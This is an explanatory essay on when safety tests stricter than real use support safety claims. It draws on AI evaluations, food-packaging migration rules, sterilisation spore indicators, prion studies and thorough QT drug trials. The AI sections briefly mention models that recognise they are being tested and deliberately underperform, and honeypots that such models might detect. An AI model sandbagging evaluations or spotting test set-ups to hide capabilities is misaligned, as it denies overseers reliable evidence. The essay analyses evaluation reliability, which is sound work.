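# Safety tests stricter than deployment: when they support a claim that an AI system is safe

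## What a stricter test is and what its results can show

Safety testers often work under worse conditions than they expect in real use. AI companies do this when they test whether a model could help someone hack a network or design a biological weapon. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes two advantages a company can give its testers over outside attackers: a copy of the model without the safety training that teaches it to refuse, and the means to train the model further for the dangerous task. If testers with those advantages get no dangerous help from the model, people who have only the public product should not get any either.

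Toxicologists reason similarly about plastic food packaging, which can release small amounts of chemicals into food. Under *Commission Regulation (EU) No 10/2011* (2011), a manufacturer may measure how much of a substance remains in the plastic and then calculate as though all of it passed into the food. A real package will usually release less, but if the full amount is within the legal limit, the manufacturer doesn't need to measure the actual release.

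Each of these is a proxy test, a substitute that people run because the real use would be too dangerous, slow or rare to observe. People also use proxies for convenience. The regulation, as quoted in the trade magazine New Food, accepts calculation because laboratory tests of migration, the passage of substances out of the packaging, are "complex, costly and time consuming". Even the laboratory test can be a proxy, since technicians may test the plastic with a food simulant, which the European Commission defines as "a test medium imitating food".

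A stricter test is a proxy test designed to reveal a hazard more readily than deployment would. Deployment means the real use of the model, drug or package. An alarm is a result that signals danger, and a clear result is one that does not. "Pass" and "fail" would be confusing here because a failure can be either one. A model that fails a hacking exercise has given a clear result, while a filter that fails under attack has raised an alarm.

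### Two meanings of "demanding"

Suppose the police want to know whether a suspect could have broken into a house, so they ask him to open a bank vault, and he can't. His failure is very little evidence that he couldn't have broken in, because a house door is much easier to open than a vault. They would have a better reason to rule him out if he couldn't work the latch on a garden gate, even though that task is less demanding.

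In a lock test, by contrast, a harder attack makes a pass stronger evidence that the lock is secure. A lock that holds against a master locksmith will very probably hold against an ordinary burglar.

AI evaluations test both what a model can do and whether its safeguards hold. When a model fails a capability test, the failure is stronger evidence that it is harmless if the task was easier than causing the real harm, or if the model had more help than it would get in deployment. Failure on extremely difficult biology problems is therefore weak evidence of harmlessness, because an attacker may not need to solve problems that hard. When a safeguard (a measure meant to keep a capable model from being misused, such as refusal training, a filter on inputs and outputs, or account bans) holds during a test, the result is stronger evidence that it works if testers put it under more pressure.

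*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) states that, in tests of ability, success at the proxy task must be necessary for success at the dangerous one. If the testers missed another route to the harm, a model can fail the proxy task and still be dangerous.

### The argument from a clear result

A clear result supports a claim of safety by way of three premises.

1. Any system that would cause the harm in deployment would also raise an alarm in this test.
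2. The test, as the testers carried it out, was able to raise an alarm.
3. It raised none.

If all three premises are true, the system would not cause the harm in deployment. The first is called the ordering assumption because it ranks the test above deployment in how readily the hazard appears. Testers make a test stricter to make this assumption more believable.

How believable the ordering assumption is depends on the subject. For packaging, physics supports it, because a plastic cannot release more of a substance than it contains unless reactions produce more. Where a manufacturer instead estimates the release with a diffusion model, the European Commission requires a model that "must never underestimate real levels of migration". For AI models, the assumption rests mostly on human judgement. Barnett and Thiergart think testers might justify it where the danger is misuse by people, provided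 the testers understand the routes to harm as well as the attackers do. They see no clear way to justify it for an AI system acting on its own, which might cause the harm by a route that requires none of the skills the proxy tasks test.

The second premise can fail even when the design is sound. In the first results from CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark in which models look for software flaws and exploit them, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of buffer overflows, a common type of flaw. A project called Naptime then gave the same model better tools and procedures, and Barnett and Thiergart report that it exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. These results are from 2024 and the model is long out of date, but the lesson about testing still applies. The first testers had fallen short in elicitation, the effort to bring out everything a model can do by prompting, tools or further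 training.

Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations cannot establish an upper limit on what a model can do, because no method shows that elicitation is complete. Taken alone, this conclusion would defeat the second premise for every test of ability. But they qualify it for misuse, where testers only have to get more out of the model than any attacker will, even if they don't reach its true limit. Stricter conditions can give testers an advantage over attackers.

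One direct way to support the second premise is a positive control, a known hazard that testers include to show that the test could have detected a problem. The philosopher of science Deborah Mayo (2018) gives an everyday example. Three scales agree that she gained about four pounds on a trip. She also weighs herself holding three copies of a one-pound book, and all three scales register the extra three pounds. Because the scales responded correctly to a known weight, she can trust their readings of her weight gain.

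Mayo adds that it would be preposterous to suppose that the scales were accurate for known weights and misleading only for unknown ones. The same supposition is less preposterous for AI models because, as Barnett and Thiergart note, a model may recognise that it is being tested and deliberately do badly. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint from a security company's research laboratory, Kaur (2026) points out that if the model under test deliberately does badly and the positive control does not, the alarm rate measured on the control overstates how well the test works. Kaur also complains that AI laboratories routinely build models suitable as controls but almost never publish how often their tests catch them.

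### Why an alarm proves less

Under the three premises, every hazardous system would raise an alarm, but a harmless system could raise one too. For example, a plastic may contain more of a substance than the limit allows and still release almost none of it.

The European Commission's packaging rules, as originally worded in 2011, took account of this by requiring a failed screening test to be confirmed with the standard migration test. Results in real food took precedence over results in simulants, which took precedence over results from screening methods. The rules ranked results by how close the test was to actual use, not by how strict it was.

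Harsh conditions can also cause effects that would not occur in use. If the prescribed time and temperature would change the plastic in a way that the worst foreseeable use would not, the European Commission has the laboratory test under the worst conditions of use that do not cause the change. Otherwise the results would describe the plastic in a state it would not reach when people eat from it.

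An alarm in a test of an AI model's ability proves that the model can do the test task. Barnett and Thiergart call this a lower bound on its capabilities. The released product still might not do harm, especially if the testers removed the model's refusals before the test.

### What the error rates do to a result

In practice no test catches every hazard, so the ordering assumption holds only to a degree. Two measures describe a test's reliability: sensitivity, the share of hazardous systems that trigger an alarm, and specificity, the share of safe systems that do not.

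If 50 of 1,000 systems are hazardous, a strict test with a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 60% raises an alarm for 49 of the hazardous systems and misses one. Of the 950 safe systems, 570 get a clear result and 380 get a false alarm. One of the 571 systems with a clear result is therefore hazardous. The table compares this test with a less sensitive one and with a random draw that gives 98 of every 100 systems an alarm.

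| Test | Sensitivity | Specificity | Clear results | Hazardous among them | Alarms | True alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict test | 98% | 60% | 571 | 1 (0.18%) | 429 | 49 (11%) |
| Less sensitive test | 70% | 60% | 585 | 15 (2.6%) | 415 | 35 (8%) |
| Drawing lots | 98% | 2% | 20 | 1 (5%) | 980 | 49 (5%) |

A clear result on the strict test is far more reliable than an alarm. Of all the systems tested, one in 20 is hazardous. Among those with a clear result, the share falls to one in 571, but nearly nine in ten alarms are false.

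Drawing lots has the same sensitivity as the strict test, but it doesn't distinguish hazardous systems from safe ones. One of the 20 systems it clears is hazardous, the same 5% rate as before testing. A stricter test therefore helps only if the added strictness reveals the hazard in hazardous systems more often than it causes false alarms in safe ones.

The same result comes more quickly from odds. A clear result multiplies the odds that a system is hazardous by

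(1 − sensitivity) ÷ specificity.

For the strict test, this ratio is 0.02 ÷ 0.60, or one thirtieth, so odds of 1 to 19 become 1 to 570. The ratio is one half for the less sensitive test and one for drawing lots. Kaur applies it to red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to make it misbehave. In an invented example, a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails against a model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall to one ninth of their previous value. If the campaign instead succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones, a failure reduces those odds by only a third. Evaluators usually report the rate at which attacks succeed, which cannot distinguish the two campaigns.

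The factor is a property of the test, but the 0.18% also depends on the share of systems that were hazardous before testing. If half of the 1,000 systems had been hazardous, the strict test would have cleared 310, of which 10, or 3.2%, would have been hazardous. Nobody has a well-founded figure for that share among AI models.

Kaur's rule is to release a system when the odds of hazard are no higher than the harm from a needless delay divided by the harm from an unsafe release. If an unsafe release is a hundred times worse than a needless delay, the odds must be 1 to 100 or lower. Passing the strict test lowers the odds from 1 to 19 to 1 to 570, which is low enough, but passing the less sensitive test lowers them only to 1 to 38.

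### Hard tests and severe tests

Mayo distinguishes hard tests from informative ones. Her minimal principle is that if a method was practically guaranteed to agree with a claim, and could hardly have found the claim's flaws, the agreement is "bad evidence, no test". She illustrates this with clinical trials at Duke University between 2007 and 2010, for which over 100 cancer patients signed up. A computer model was supposed to predict which chemotherapy would help each patient. Its developers had checked it by cross-validation, in which researchers hold back part of the data and see whether the model predicts it. Cross-validation is respected and fairly demanding, but according to a student who raised the alarm, the team had dropped the samples that did not fit, more than half of the total. Statisticians who kept the data separate found that the model's predictions were no better than chance.

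The positive principle is close to the three premises above. According to Mayo (2004), testers have good grounds to think a system is free of an error if their test did not find the error and almost certainly would have found it had it been present. *Severe Testing* (Mayo, 2025) requires both that the data agree with the claim and that, with high probability, the claim would not have passed so well if it were false. Mayo calls a claim "severely tested" only if it has passed severely, not if it has merely undergone a stringent test.

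When the claim is that a system is safe, the second condition requires the test to be sensitive. Drawing lots meets this condition because a hazardous system would have had a 98% chance of an alarm, but it fails the first condition. In one version of that condition, which Mayo developed with Aris Spanos, a result agrees with a claim only if it is more probable when the claim is true than when it is false. A clear result from the lottery has a probability of 2% in both cases. A severe test therefore needs some specificity as well as sensitivity. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) applies Mayo's approach to software evaluation. Its procedure tests the claim that an algorithm predicts what it is supposed to predict, and is designed to expose, with high probability, algorithms that do not.

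Some Bayesian statisticians dispute Mayo's account. They measure evidence by how much more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another, as the odds calculation above does. The two schools mostly agree about a single test with fixed rules, but they disagree about tests where the testers make choices along the way, such as continuing until the results look good. Mayo thinks such choices weaken the evidence. Noah van Dongen, Jan Sprenger and Eric-Jan Wagenmakers, to whom her paper replies, hold that the data carry the same weight however severe the test was.

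Her other objection, which bears more directly on AI evaluation, is that comparing only two hypotheses can make one look well supported when it has hardly been tested. Seeing one white swan refutes "all swans are black", so it overwhelmingly favours "90% of swans are white" over that hypothesis, but it does not establish that 90% of swans are white. Kaur's benchmark calculations compare a given rate of harm with exactly half that rate. A clean result can therefore favour the lower rate without ruling out the rates in between.

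### When nothing happens in n trials

An upper bound on the rate avoids that difficulty because it excludes every higher value. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended such a bound to surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of keyhole operations without a death or complication. If an event has not occurred in n cases, and n is greater than 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n. A surgeon with 100 operations and no complications can therefore exclude only complication rates above about 3%.

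If the true rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without an event is (1 − p)ⁿ. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3, so setting this chance equal to 0.05 and solving gives p ≈ 3/n, which is called the rule of three.

Kaur applies the rule to AI models. If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, the upper bound on its rate of harmful answers is 0.57%, or roughly one in 174. That may be reassuring if the harm is a rude reply, but not if it is instructions that could kill thousands. A model that gave a harmful answer once in 1,000 prompts would have a 59% chance of giving none in 520. The bound also assumes that the prompts are independent, but test prompts are often variations on a few templates. If they come in families of 25 with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each family, they provide about as much information as a set of independent prompts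 29% the size.

By the same arithmetic, a stricter test can detect a hazardous system in fewer trials. Suppose a system would do harm in one out of 10,000 real uses. By Kaur's figures, testers who imitate real use need almost 30,000 trials to bring the chance of missing it below 5%. If harsher conditions raise the rate of harm to one in 100, they need 299.

However, the bound applies only to the rate of harm in the test. Kaur points out that without an assumption linking the test to deployment, it places no limit on the rate in deployment, because the harm could be concentrated in requests that the test hardly covered. The ordering assumption can provide this link if it holds for rates, meaning that harm is at least as frequent in the test as in deployment. Any limit on the test rate then also applies to the deployment rate.

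The rule of three also applies to claims about sensitivity. If testers try their method on 30 known hazards and it raises an alarm for all 30, they have shown only that it probably misses fewer than about one in ten. To support the 98% in the table, they would need about 150 known hazards with no misses, which is a lot to find or build when the hazards are dangerous AI models.

### The ways in which a test can be stricter

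Testers can raise the dose, as toxicologists do when they give rodents far more of a chemical than people will ever encounter. They can choose a harder challenge, such as hardy spores for a steriliser or an expert attacker for a model's safeguards. They can give the testers more access than outsiders have, including the right to retrain the model, and some train a model to do harm before its release to see how harmful it could become. They can remove safeguards and test a helpful-only model, a version trained to answer every request. They can also add temptation with "honeypots", which Barnett and Thiergart describe as situations in which an AI system could apparently do harm without anyone noticing. They think honeypots can reveal bad behaviour but can never give robust evidence of its absence, because a sophisticated system might recognise the set-up.

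A test that is stricter in one of these ways can be laxer in another. Testers with a helpful-only model may have a week and a small budget, while a state's hackers have months. The testers also lose their advantage in access if someone steals or leaks the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), because attackers can then remove the refusals themselves.

Food packaging offers a case in which the trade can be put into figures. Under the European Commission's rules as they stood at the end of 2020, a laboratory testing a package meant to hold food for 30 days at 15 °C keeps it in contact with the simulant for 10 days at 20 °C. The test is warmer than the use and lasts a third as long. For longer storage the same rules contain an equation that converts time at one temperature into time at another:

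t₂ = t₁ × exp(9627 × (1/T₂ − 1/T₁)),

where t₁ and T₁ are the time and temperature of use, t₂ and T₂ those of the test, and the temperatures are in kelvin. The rules do not apply it to storage of a month or less, but if one does so anyway, 30 days at 15 °C come to about 17 days at 20 °C. By that reckoning the 10-day test is laxer than the use it stands for, in spite of the extra warmth. AI evaluators have no such equation for weighing a missing refusal against an attacker's extra months.

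## Sterilisation: testing with spores tougher than the real germs

Hospitals and manufacturers sterilise surgical instruments, implants and syringes with steam, or with a gas such as ethylene oxide if the material can't withstand the heat. The usual target is a chance of no more than one in a million that an item still carries a live germ. They can't confirm this by testing the finished items, because by the rule of three they would have to test about three million and find no germs, and testing would spoil them.

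Technicians test the steriliser with bacterial spores that are harder to kill than the real germs. Spores are the dormant, hardy form in which some bacteria survive bad conditions. A biological indicator is a strip of paper, a thread or a piece of metal that carries a known number of live spores. Leiva (2026), a lesson for hospital sterilisation staff, names *Geobacillus stearothermophilus* as the common choice for steam and *Bacillus atrophaeus* for ethylene oxide. A commercial steam indicator such as Avantor's *Bionova® 24 h Biological Indicator for Steam 10⁶* holds a million spores. Technicians put indicators in the places that the steam reaches least well, run the cycle, and then keep the indicators warm in a nutrient medium, typically for a week. The cycle passes the test if nothing grows, and any growth is a warning that it may have failed to sterilise the load.

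The ordering assumption here is that any cycle that leaves live germs on a product would also leave live spores in an indicator. Sterilisation engineers can check this assumption with arithmetic, unlike most users of stricter tests.

### The survival law

Under steady conditions, each minute of steam kills the same fraction of the spores still alive. One number therefore describes their resistance: the D-value, which is the time needed to kill 90% of them. If N₀ spores are alive at the start, the number expected to be alive after a time t is N(t), where

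log₁₀ N(t) = log₁₀ N₀ − t/D.

Suppose D is 2 minutes and an indicator starts with a million spores. Each D-value divides the number of live spores by ten, so after 12 minutes, or six D-values, the expected number is one. After 24 minutes it is one millionth, so about one indicator in a million would still hold a live spore. The table compares these spores with two kinds of germ that might be on the product.

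| | Number at start | D-value | Expected after 12 minutes | Expected after 24 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator spores | 1,000,000 | 2 minutes | 1 | 1 in a million |
| Ordinary germs | 100 | 0.5 minutes | 10⁻²² | 10⁻⁴⁶ |
| Hardy germs | 100 | 4 minutes | 0.1 | 1 in 10,000 |

The 10⁻⁴⁶ figure isn't realistic, since a faulty valve is far more likely than that, but the cycle clearly meets the target for ordinary germs by a wide margin. For the hardy germs, it misses the target by a factor of 100, even though there were only 100 of them at the start. For a product with 100 germs, the 24-minute cycle meets the target only if their D-value is 3 minutes or less.

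### The half-cycle method

Testers run half the sterilisation cycle so that surviving spores are common enough to detect. They would learn little from the full cycle alone. If it left a live spore on one indicator in a million, they would almost certainly find none, but they would probably also find none if it left one on every thousandth indicator.

The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Sterilization of Health Care Products* (2019), which reprints guidance that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) issued in 2009, sets out the procedure. ISO's *Sterilization of health care products* (2019), part 7 of the ISO 11138 series on biological indicators, has since replaced the 2009 guidance but offers the same choice of methods. The half-cycle method, also known as overkill, assumes that the indicator is a greater challenge than the germs naturally present on the product (the bioburden),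 that half the cycle reduces the spores by at least six logs (a factor of a million), and that the full cycle reduces them by at least twelve.

Testers can observe the first six logs but infer the other six from the survival law. That inference fails if a few spores die more slowly than the rest and the curve flattens towards the end. The Bureau of Indian Standards guards against this by requiring the logarithm of the survivor count to fall in a roughly straight line over time. The requirement is loose, because a straight line only has to account for 80% of the variation in the data.

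After a six-log kill, an average of one spore survives per indicator, so about 37% of indicators (e⁻¹) have no survivors and the other 63% grow. After seven logs about 10% grow, and after eight logs about 1%. If none of 20 indicators grows after the half cycle, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/20 expected survivors per indicator, or a reduction of at least 6.8 logs. The full cycle would then achieve more than 13 logs. This calculation requires all 20 indicators to have had the same exposure. Indicators scattered around the chamber do not count as repeats, because the killing is stronger in some places than in others.

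As a positive control, testers can incubate an indicator that has not been through the steriliser. If its spores also fail to grow, they were dead from the start or the medium was bad. The standard also requires testers to record physical or chemical measurements, such as temperature and pressure, and to accept the process only if these are within limits too.

An alarm after a full cycle is weaker evidence about the products than a clear result. Mesa Labs' *What is the D-ifference in D-value?*, a newsletter from an indicator manufacturer, explains that when an indicator survives, the cycle has lost the extra killing designed into it. In the example above, the steriliser might have delivered the equivalent of 12 minutes instead of 24, and products with 100 ordinary germs would still almost certainly be sterile. A defective indicator or contamination at the laboratory may also have caused the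 alarm, so technicians check whether the bacterium that grew is the one they put in. Even so, local policy may require the manufacturer to reject the whole lot.

Testing with tougher spores also rules out gentler cycles that would have been safe. A manufacturer can instead measure how many germs its product carries and how resistant they are, then choose a shorter cycle based on the results. The trade magazine Pharmaceutical Technology notes that this exposes the product to less heat, which matters for containers already filled with a drug. But the manufacturer then has to keep monitoring the germs, whose numbers can change with the raw materials or the season.

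### Showing that the spores are tougher

Indicator manufacturers measure the D-value in a resistometer, a vessel that delivers precisely controlled exposures. In one standard method, they expose groups of at least 20 indicators for a series of different times. The series must include a time after which all the indicators show growth, two after which only some do, and two in a row after which none do. This measures how much exposure the spores can survive. The label on Avantor's indicator, for example, gives a D-value of at least 1.5 minutes at 121 °C. For steam, CEN's *EN ISO 11138-3:2017* (2017), the European edition of the relevant part of ISO 11138, allows other strains in place of *G. stearothermophilus* if the manufacturer shows that they perform equivalently.

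The D-value applies to the whole indicator, not to the species. Drying the same spores onto a different surface, or taking the strip out of its packaging, can make them more or less resistant. Position also matters, because spores deep inside a long, narrow tube may get much less steam or gas than spores on an open tray.

A process challenge device reproduces this difficulty in a standard form. One version is a coiled tube with the spores in a gas-tight capsule at one end, which imitates a long hollow instrument. Another is a wrapped pack of porous sheets with indicators inside. Staff can retrieve the spores without taking a real product apart. ISO 11135, the standard for ethylene oxide sterilisation, as quoted by Mesa Labs, requires the device to present a challenge "equivalent or greater than the challenge presented by the natural bioburden" at the part of the product that is hardest to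 sterilise.

To check that the spores are tougher than the bioburden, a manufacturer can run cycles too short to kill everything and see which survives longer. It would have to test several exposure times, or measure the germs' own D-value, because a single short cycle could mislead it. With the hardy germs in the table, a 12-minute cycle would leave live spores in 63% of the indicators but live germs on only about 10% of the products. The spores would seem tougher, but only because there were 10,000 times as many of them. The two survival curves cross at 16 minutes, and by the end of the full cycle the hardy germs are a hundred times as likely to survive.

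The Bureau of Indian Standards acknowledges that some organisms are more resistant than the indicator spores. A manufacturer that finds one on its product can use the organism itself in the tests, use an indicator with more spores, or lengthen the cycle in proportion to the difference in resistance. Doubling the 24 minutes would cut the chance of a hardy germ surviving to one in ten billion, and 32 minutes would have met the target. These remedies all depend on someone having checked the product for resistant organisms. Leiva calls for spores more resistant than the "typical product bioburden", but a new batch of material can bring in an untypical germ.

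### Prions

Prions are misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold in the same way. In people they cause Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (CJD), which destroys the brain and is always fatal. Patients have caught it from tissue grafts and hormone treatment, so hospitals worry about instruments used in brain surgery. According to the review *Recent Advances in Prion Inactivation by Plasma Sterilizer*, 20 minutes of steam at 121 °C, a common treatment for bacteria and viruses, does not remove the risk of infection. The World Health Organization recommends 18 minutes at 134 °C.

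That may not be enough either. Mohri, Matsuura and colleagues (2026), in *A two-step processing method is recommended*, coated steel wires with brain tissue from CJD patients and implanted them in the brains of mice bred to be susceptible to human prions. They tested M1 and V2, the two prion types that account for most cases passed on by medical treatment. After 20 minutes of steam at 134 °C, the V2 wires infected none of ten mice, but the M1 wires infected all six. The M1 mice became ill after 250 days on average, compared with 174 for mice given untreated wires, so the heat had probably destroyed some of the infectivity. The wires were not washed before steaming, which made the experiment harsher than good hospital practice.

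A steam indicator would not have shown a problem in that cycle. Engineers usually assume that steam kills spores ten times faster for each 10 °C rise in temperature. On that assumption, spores with a D-value of 1.5 minutes at 121 °C undergo a twelve-log reduction in less than a minute at 134 °C, and the cycle lasted 20 minutes.

Much cooler treatments worked on the same prions. Mohri and colleagues found no infection in six mice after soaking M1 wires for five minutes at 90 °C in a 0.5% solution of an alkaline cleaner that hospitals use. If the 10 °C rule holds at 90 °C, heat alone would take more than 30 hours to kill nine in ten of the indicator spores. The alkali might kill them faster, but anyone using a cycle designed around prions would have to test that separately. An organism or a protein is therefore only "tougher" against a particular treatment. M1 withstood steam better than V2,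 but V2 seemed to withstand strong sodium hydroxide better. After an hour in it, V2 infected seven of 11 mice and M1 infected two of six, though the groups were too small for much confidence in the comparison.

Small groups also limit what the clear results prove. Mohri and colleagues infer from theirs that the M1 infectivity had fallen to the level of brain tissue diluted a hundred million times. But untreated wires at that dilution infected only one mouse in six, so all six mice in a group could easily stay healthy by chance. At a dilution of one million, untreated wires infected all six. The clear results are therefore good evidence that infectivity fell below the level of the one-million dilution, but weaker evidence that it fell to the level of the hundred-million dilution.

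The choice of prion matters as much as the choice of spore. *Evaluation of the application for new alternative biodiesel production process*, a European Food Safety Authority opinion, reports a claim by the company applying for approval that CJD prions are more than 100,000 times harder to inactivate than 263K, a hamster strain that laboratories commonly use. A process tested only on 263K could look safe and still leave CJD prions infectious. The company also argues that any process that destroys prions must destroy heat-resistant spores and viruses, because prions are so resistant to heat. That argument is reasonable if the process works by heat, but it would not apply to one that relies on chemicals.

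### A harmless stand-in for *Salmonella*

Food manufacturers have a similar problem with *Salmonella*, which can survive for long periods in dry foods. In a 2009 outbreak in the United States, 283 people fell ill from pepper that a producer had added to ready-to-eat salami after the step meant to kill germs. Manufacturers can't sensibly bring *Salmonella* into a factory to test a roaster or a steam treatment, so many use a harmless bacterium, *Enterococcus faecium* NRRL B-2354, instead.

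The margin here is much thinner than with spores. *Effect of Physical Structures of Food Matrices on Heat Resistance* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual recommendation as a stand-in with heat resistance similar to the target's or slightly higher. In its heating tests on wheat kernels and flour, the stand-in, a strain of *E. faecium*, was more resistant than a mixture of *Salmonella* strains. *A Risk‐Based Framework for Ranking Microbiological Hazards and Identifying Mitigation Strategies* (den Besten, Harris and colleagues, 2026) reports that the stand-in was also tougher than *Salmonella* on peppercorns, but that the two did not differ significantly on cumin. A small experiment can miss a real difference, so *Salmonella* might be slightly tougher on cumin.

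With other treatments, the test organism does not always match the germ it stands in for. The study *Ultraviolet (UV-C) inactivation of Enterococcus faecium, Salmonella choleraesuis and Salmonella typhimurium* tested ultraviolet light on pig plasma. *E. faecium* died off much as *S. choleraesuis* did but significantly differently from *S. typhimurium*, and the researchers concluded that it was not a good stand-in for *S. typhimurium*.

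The food can change a germ's resistance by more than the difference between two species. *Heat Treatment and Storage of Frass From Black Soldier Fly Larvae*, a study of insect droppings as fertiliser, cites measurements of *Salmonella* in cornmeal at 60 °C. The D-value was 37.5 minutes at 16% moisture and 2.4 minutes at 28%. In almond flour at 10% moisture, it was 24 minutes at 62 °C and 7 minutes at 68 °C. A stand-in with a D-value of 10 minutes in the moist cornmeal would be about four times as tough as *Salmonella* there, but it might be weaker than *Salmonella* in the dry cornmeal. Den Besten and colleagues therefore want evidence that the stand-in is at least as resistant as the germ in the same food and under the same treatment. On that basis, they consider *E. faecium* suitable for many uses but not all.

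Steam sterilisation meets the same standard more easily because the spores and the ordinary germs die from the same cause, and laboratories can measure beforehand how fast each dies. Those measurements show which will last longer and by how much. The conclusion covers only germs that are less of a challenge than the spores, in number and resistance together, and someone must have checked that the product carries no others. Both editions of the ISO guidance accordingly warn that biological indicators, which test the process, are not intended to show that the products in a load are sterile.

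## Heart-rhythm tests for new drugs: proving that the test could have found the harm

The heart muscle has to reset itself electrically after each beat, and some medicines for allergies, nausea and infections slow this reset. On an electrocardiogram (ECG), the delay appears as a longer QT interval, the time from the start of the signal that makes the heart's main chambers contract to the end of their reset. A longer interval is harmless in itself, but it raises the risk of torsade de pointes, an abnormal fast rhythm that can cause sudden death. Johannesen (2014) counts 14 drugs that left the market worldwide because they increased this risk.

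Ordinary drug trials are too small to reveal something so rare. Suppose a drug causes torsade in one of 20,000 patients. A company that has given it to 3,000 people has an 86% chance of seeing no cases, but if a million people then take the drug, about 50 will develop torsade.

The harm from terfenadine, an antihistamine once used for hay fever, was even harder to catch. Enzymes normally break down most of a dose before it can reach the heart, but some other medicines block those enzymes, leaving far more terfenadine in the blood. *A systematic strategy for estimating hERG block potency and its implications* (Ridder, Leishman and colleagues, 2020) suggests that such interactions may explain the torsade cases. A trial that gave healthy people the usual dose of terfenadine alone could easily have missed the harm.

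### The thorough QT study

Companies can't wait for cases of torsade, so they measure the QT interval instead. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) writes shared guidelines for drug regulators in the United States, the European Union, Japan and elsewhere. ICH's *The Clinical Evaluation of QT/QTc Interval Prolongation and Proarrhythmic Potential* (2005), known as E14, recommends a "thorough QT study" for most new drugs that reach the bloodstream.

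Researchers give healthy volunteers the new drug, a placebo and a drug known to lengthen QT. Each volunteer takes either one of the three or all three in turn. The researchers record ECGs several times, including when the drug's concentration in the blood is near its peak. QT shortens as the heart speeds up, so they correct each reading for heart rate to get a value called QTc. A common formula, Fridericia's, divides QT by the cube root of the time between beats in seconds.

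The dose makes this a stricter test. If it is safe, researchers raise the drug's concentration in the blood to a substantial multiple of the highest level they expect in treatment. They can also give the drug with something that blocks its breakdown, which would have reproduced the conditions that made terfenadine dangerous.

The choice of volunteers makes the study laxer. ICH suggests leaving out people with heart failure, low potassium or a family history of long QT, who are more prone to torsade. This matters less because the researchers are measuring QT rather than waiting for torsade. In its questions and answers on the guideline, published by the European Medicines Agency (EMA), ICH considers it unlikely that age, sex or illness would change a drug's effect on QT much, except by changing how much of the drug is in the blood. The high dose already allows for that.

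At each time point, the researchers subtract the average change in QTc on placebo from the average change on the drug. The result is negative, meaning that they found no worrying effect on QTc, if the upper bound of the one-sided 95% confidence interval for the largest of these differences is below 10 milliseconds (ms). ICH chose this limit to give reasonable assurance that the true average effect is no more than about 5 ms, because drugs with an effect this small do not appear to cause torsade.

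The ordering assumption therefore rests on experience with earlier drugs, rather than on a law like the survival law that sterilisation engineers use in their calculations. ICH calls the QT interval "an imperfect biomarker" and says only that most drugs that have caused torsade clearly lengthen the interval.

Five milliseconds is little more than 1% of a typical QT interval of 400 ms, and a person's QT also varies with posture, meals and the time of day. Under the decision rule, more random noise hurts the drug's manufacturer by causing more false alarms, but it does not clear more dangerous drugs. The upper bound is the estimated effect plus 1.645 standard errors, so with a standard error of 2 ms, the estimate must be below 6.7 ms to keep the bound under 10 ms. At any one time point, a drug with a true effect of 5 ms has about an 80% chance of passing, and a drug with a true effect of 10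 ms has a 5% chance. If careless work doubles the standard error, the first drug's chance falls to about 35%, while the second drug's stays at 5%.

### The positive control

The upper bound does not protect against errors that make every effect look smaller than it is. The volunteers may not have swallowed their pills, or the software may misread where the QT interval ends. The estimate would then be too low, but the confidence interval could still be narrow. Researchers include a positive control to detect such errors.

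They usually choose moxifloxacin, an antibiotic that lengthens QT by a known amount. *A Single Supratherapeutic Dose of Atogepant Does Not Affect Cardiac Repolarization*, a study of a migraine drug, reported that moxifloxacin lengthened QT by an average of 9.6 ms after two hours, 10.3 ms after three and 9.5 ms after four. *No Evidence of QTc Interval Prolongation With Baxdrostat Treatment*, a 2025 study, reported an effect of 13.0 ms from the same dose of moxifloxacin, using a statistical model that related the effect to the antibiotic's concentration in the blood.

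EMA's guidance sets two conditions for the control. The lower bound of the one-sided 95% confidence interval for its effect must be above zero, which shows that the study can detect some lengthening. The study must also be able to detect an effect of about 5 ms. Researchers can show this with a control whose lower bound is above 5 ms, or with a weaker control whose usual effect they know precisely. In either case, the size and timing of the effect should be close to what is usual for that control. A study that meets these conditions has what drug researchers call assay sensitivity.

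*A randomized, placebo-controlled repeat-dose thorough QT study of inhaled loxapine* tested two 10 mg doses of an antipsychotic, with usable ECG data from 44 volunteers. For loxapine, the highest upper bound on QT prolongation across 12 time points was 6.31 ms, five minutes after the second dose. For moxifloxacin, the lower bound was above 5 ms at nine of the 12 time points. Loxapine passed the test because the study could detect an effect of the size that worries regulators and found none that large for the drug.

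A hypothetical second study could have the same 6.31 ms for loxapine but an estimated effect of only 2 ms for moxifloxacin, with a lower bound of −0.5 ms. That study would not clear loxapine. It would have failed to detect the effect of a drug known to lengthen QT, so it could have missed loxapine's effect too.

A control can also fail by showing an effect that is detectable but too small. If moxifloxacin had shown an effect of 5 ms with a lower bound of 3 ms, the study would have detected only half the usual effect. If the same fault had halved loxapine's effect, the correct upper bound would be about 12.6 ms, which is over the limit.

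Choosing a control with a very large effect doesn't solve this problem. Mayo's three books were a better check on whether she could detect a four-pound weight gain than a sack of cement would have been. EMA's document notes that a large effect leaves doubt about whether the study could detect an effect of 5 ms. It suggests checking whether the study still detects the control's effect at times when that effect is weaker.

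*Moxifloxacin Increases Heart Rate in Humans* describes how moxifloxacin hides part of its own effect on the QT interval. The drug speeds up the heart, and Fridericia's formula doesn't fully correct for rates above 60 beats a minute, so the corrected QT comes out too short. A sound study may therefore have trouble proving its sensitivity.

Since 2015, ICH has allowed companies to do without a positive control if they test a high enough dose. They usually need data at twice the "high clinical exposure", which is the average peak concentration when patients take the maximum dose under the circumstances that raise the concentration most, such as kidney disease or an interaction with another medicine. If a drug's effect is proportional to its concentration, doubling the exposure doubles the effect, so a study that detects only half of it will still show an effect as large as the one at the high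 clinical exposure.

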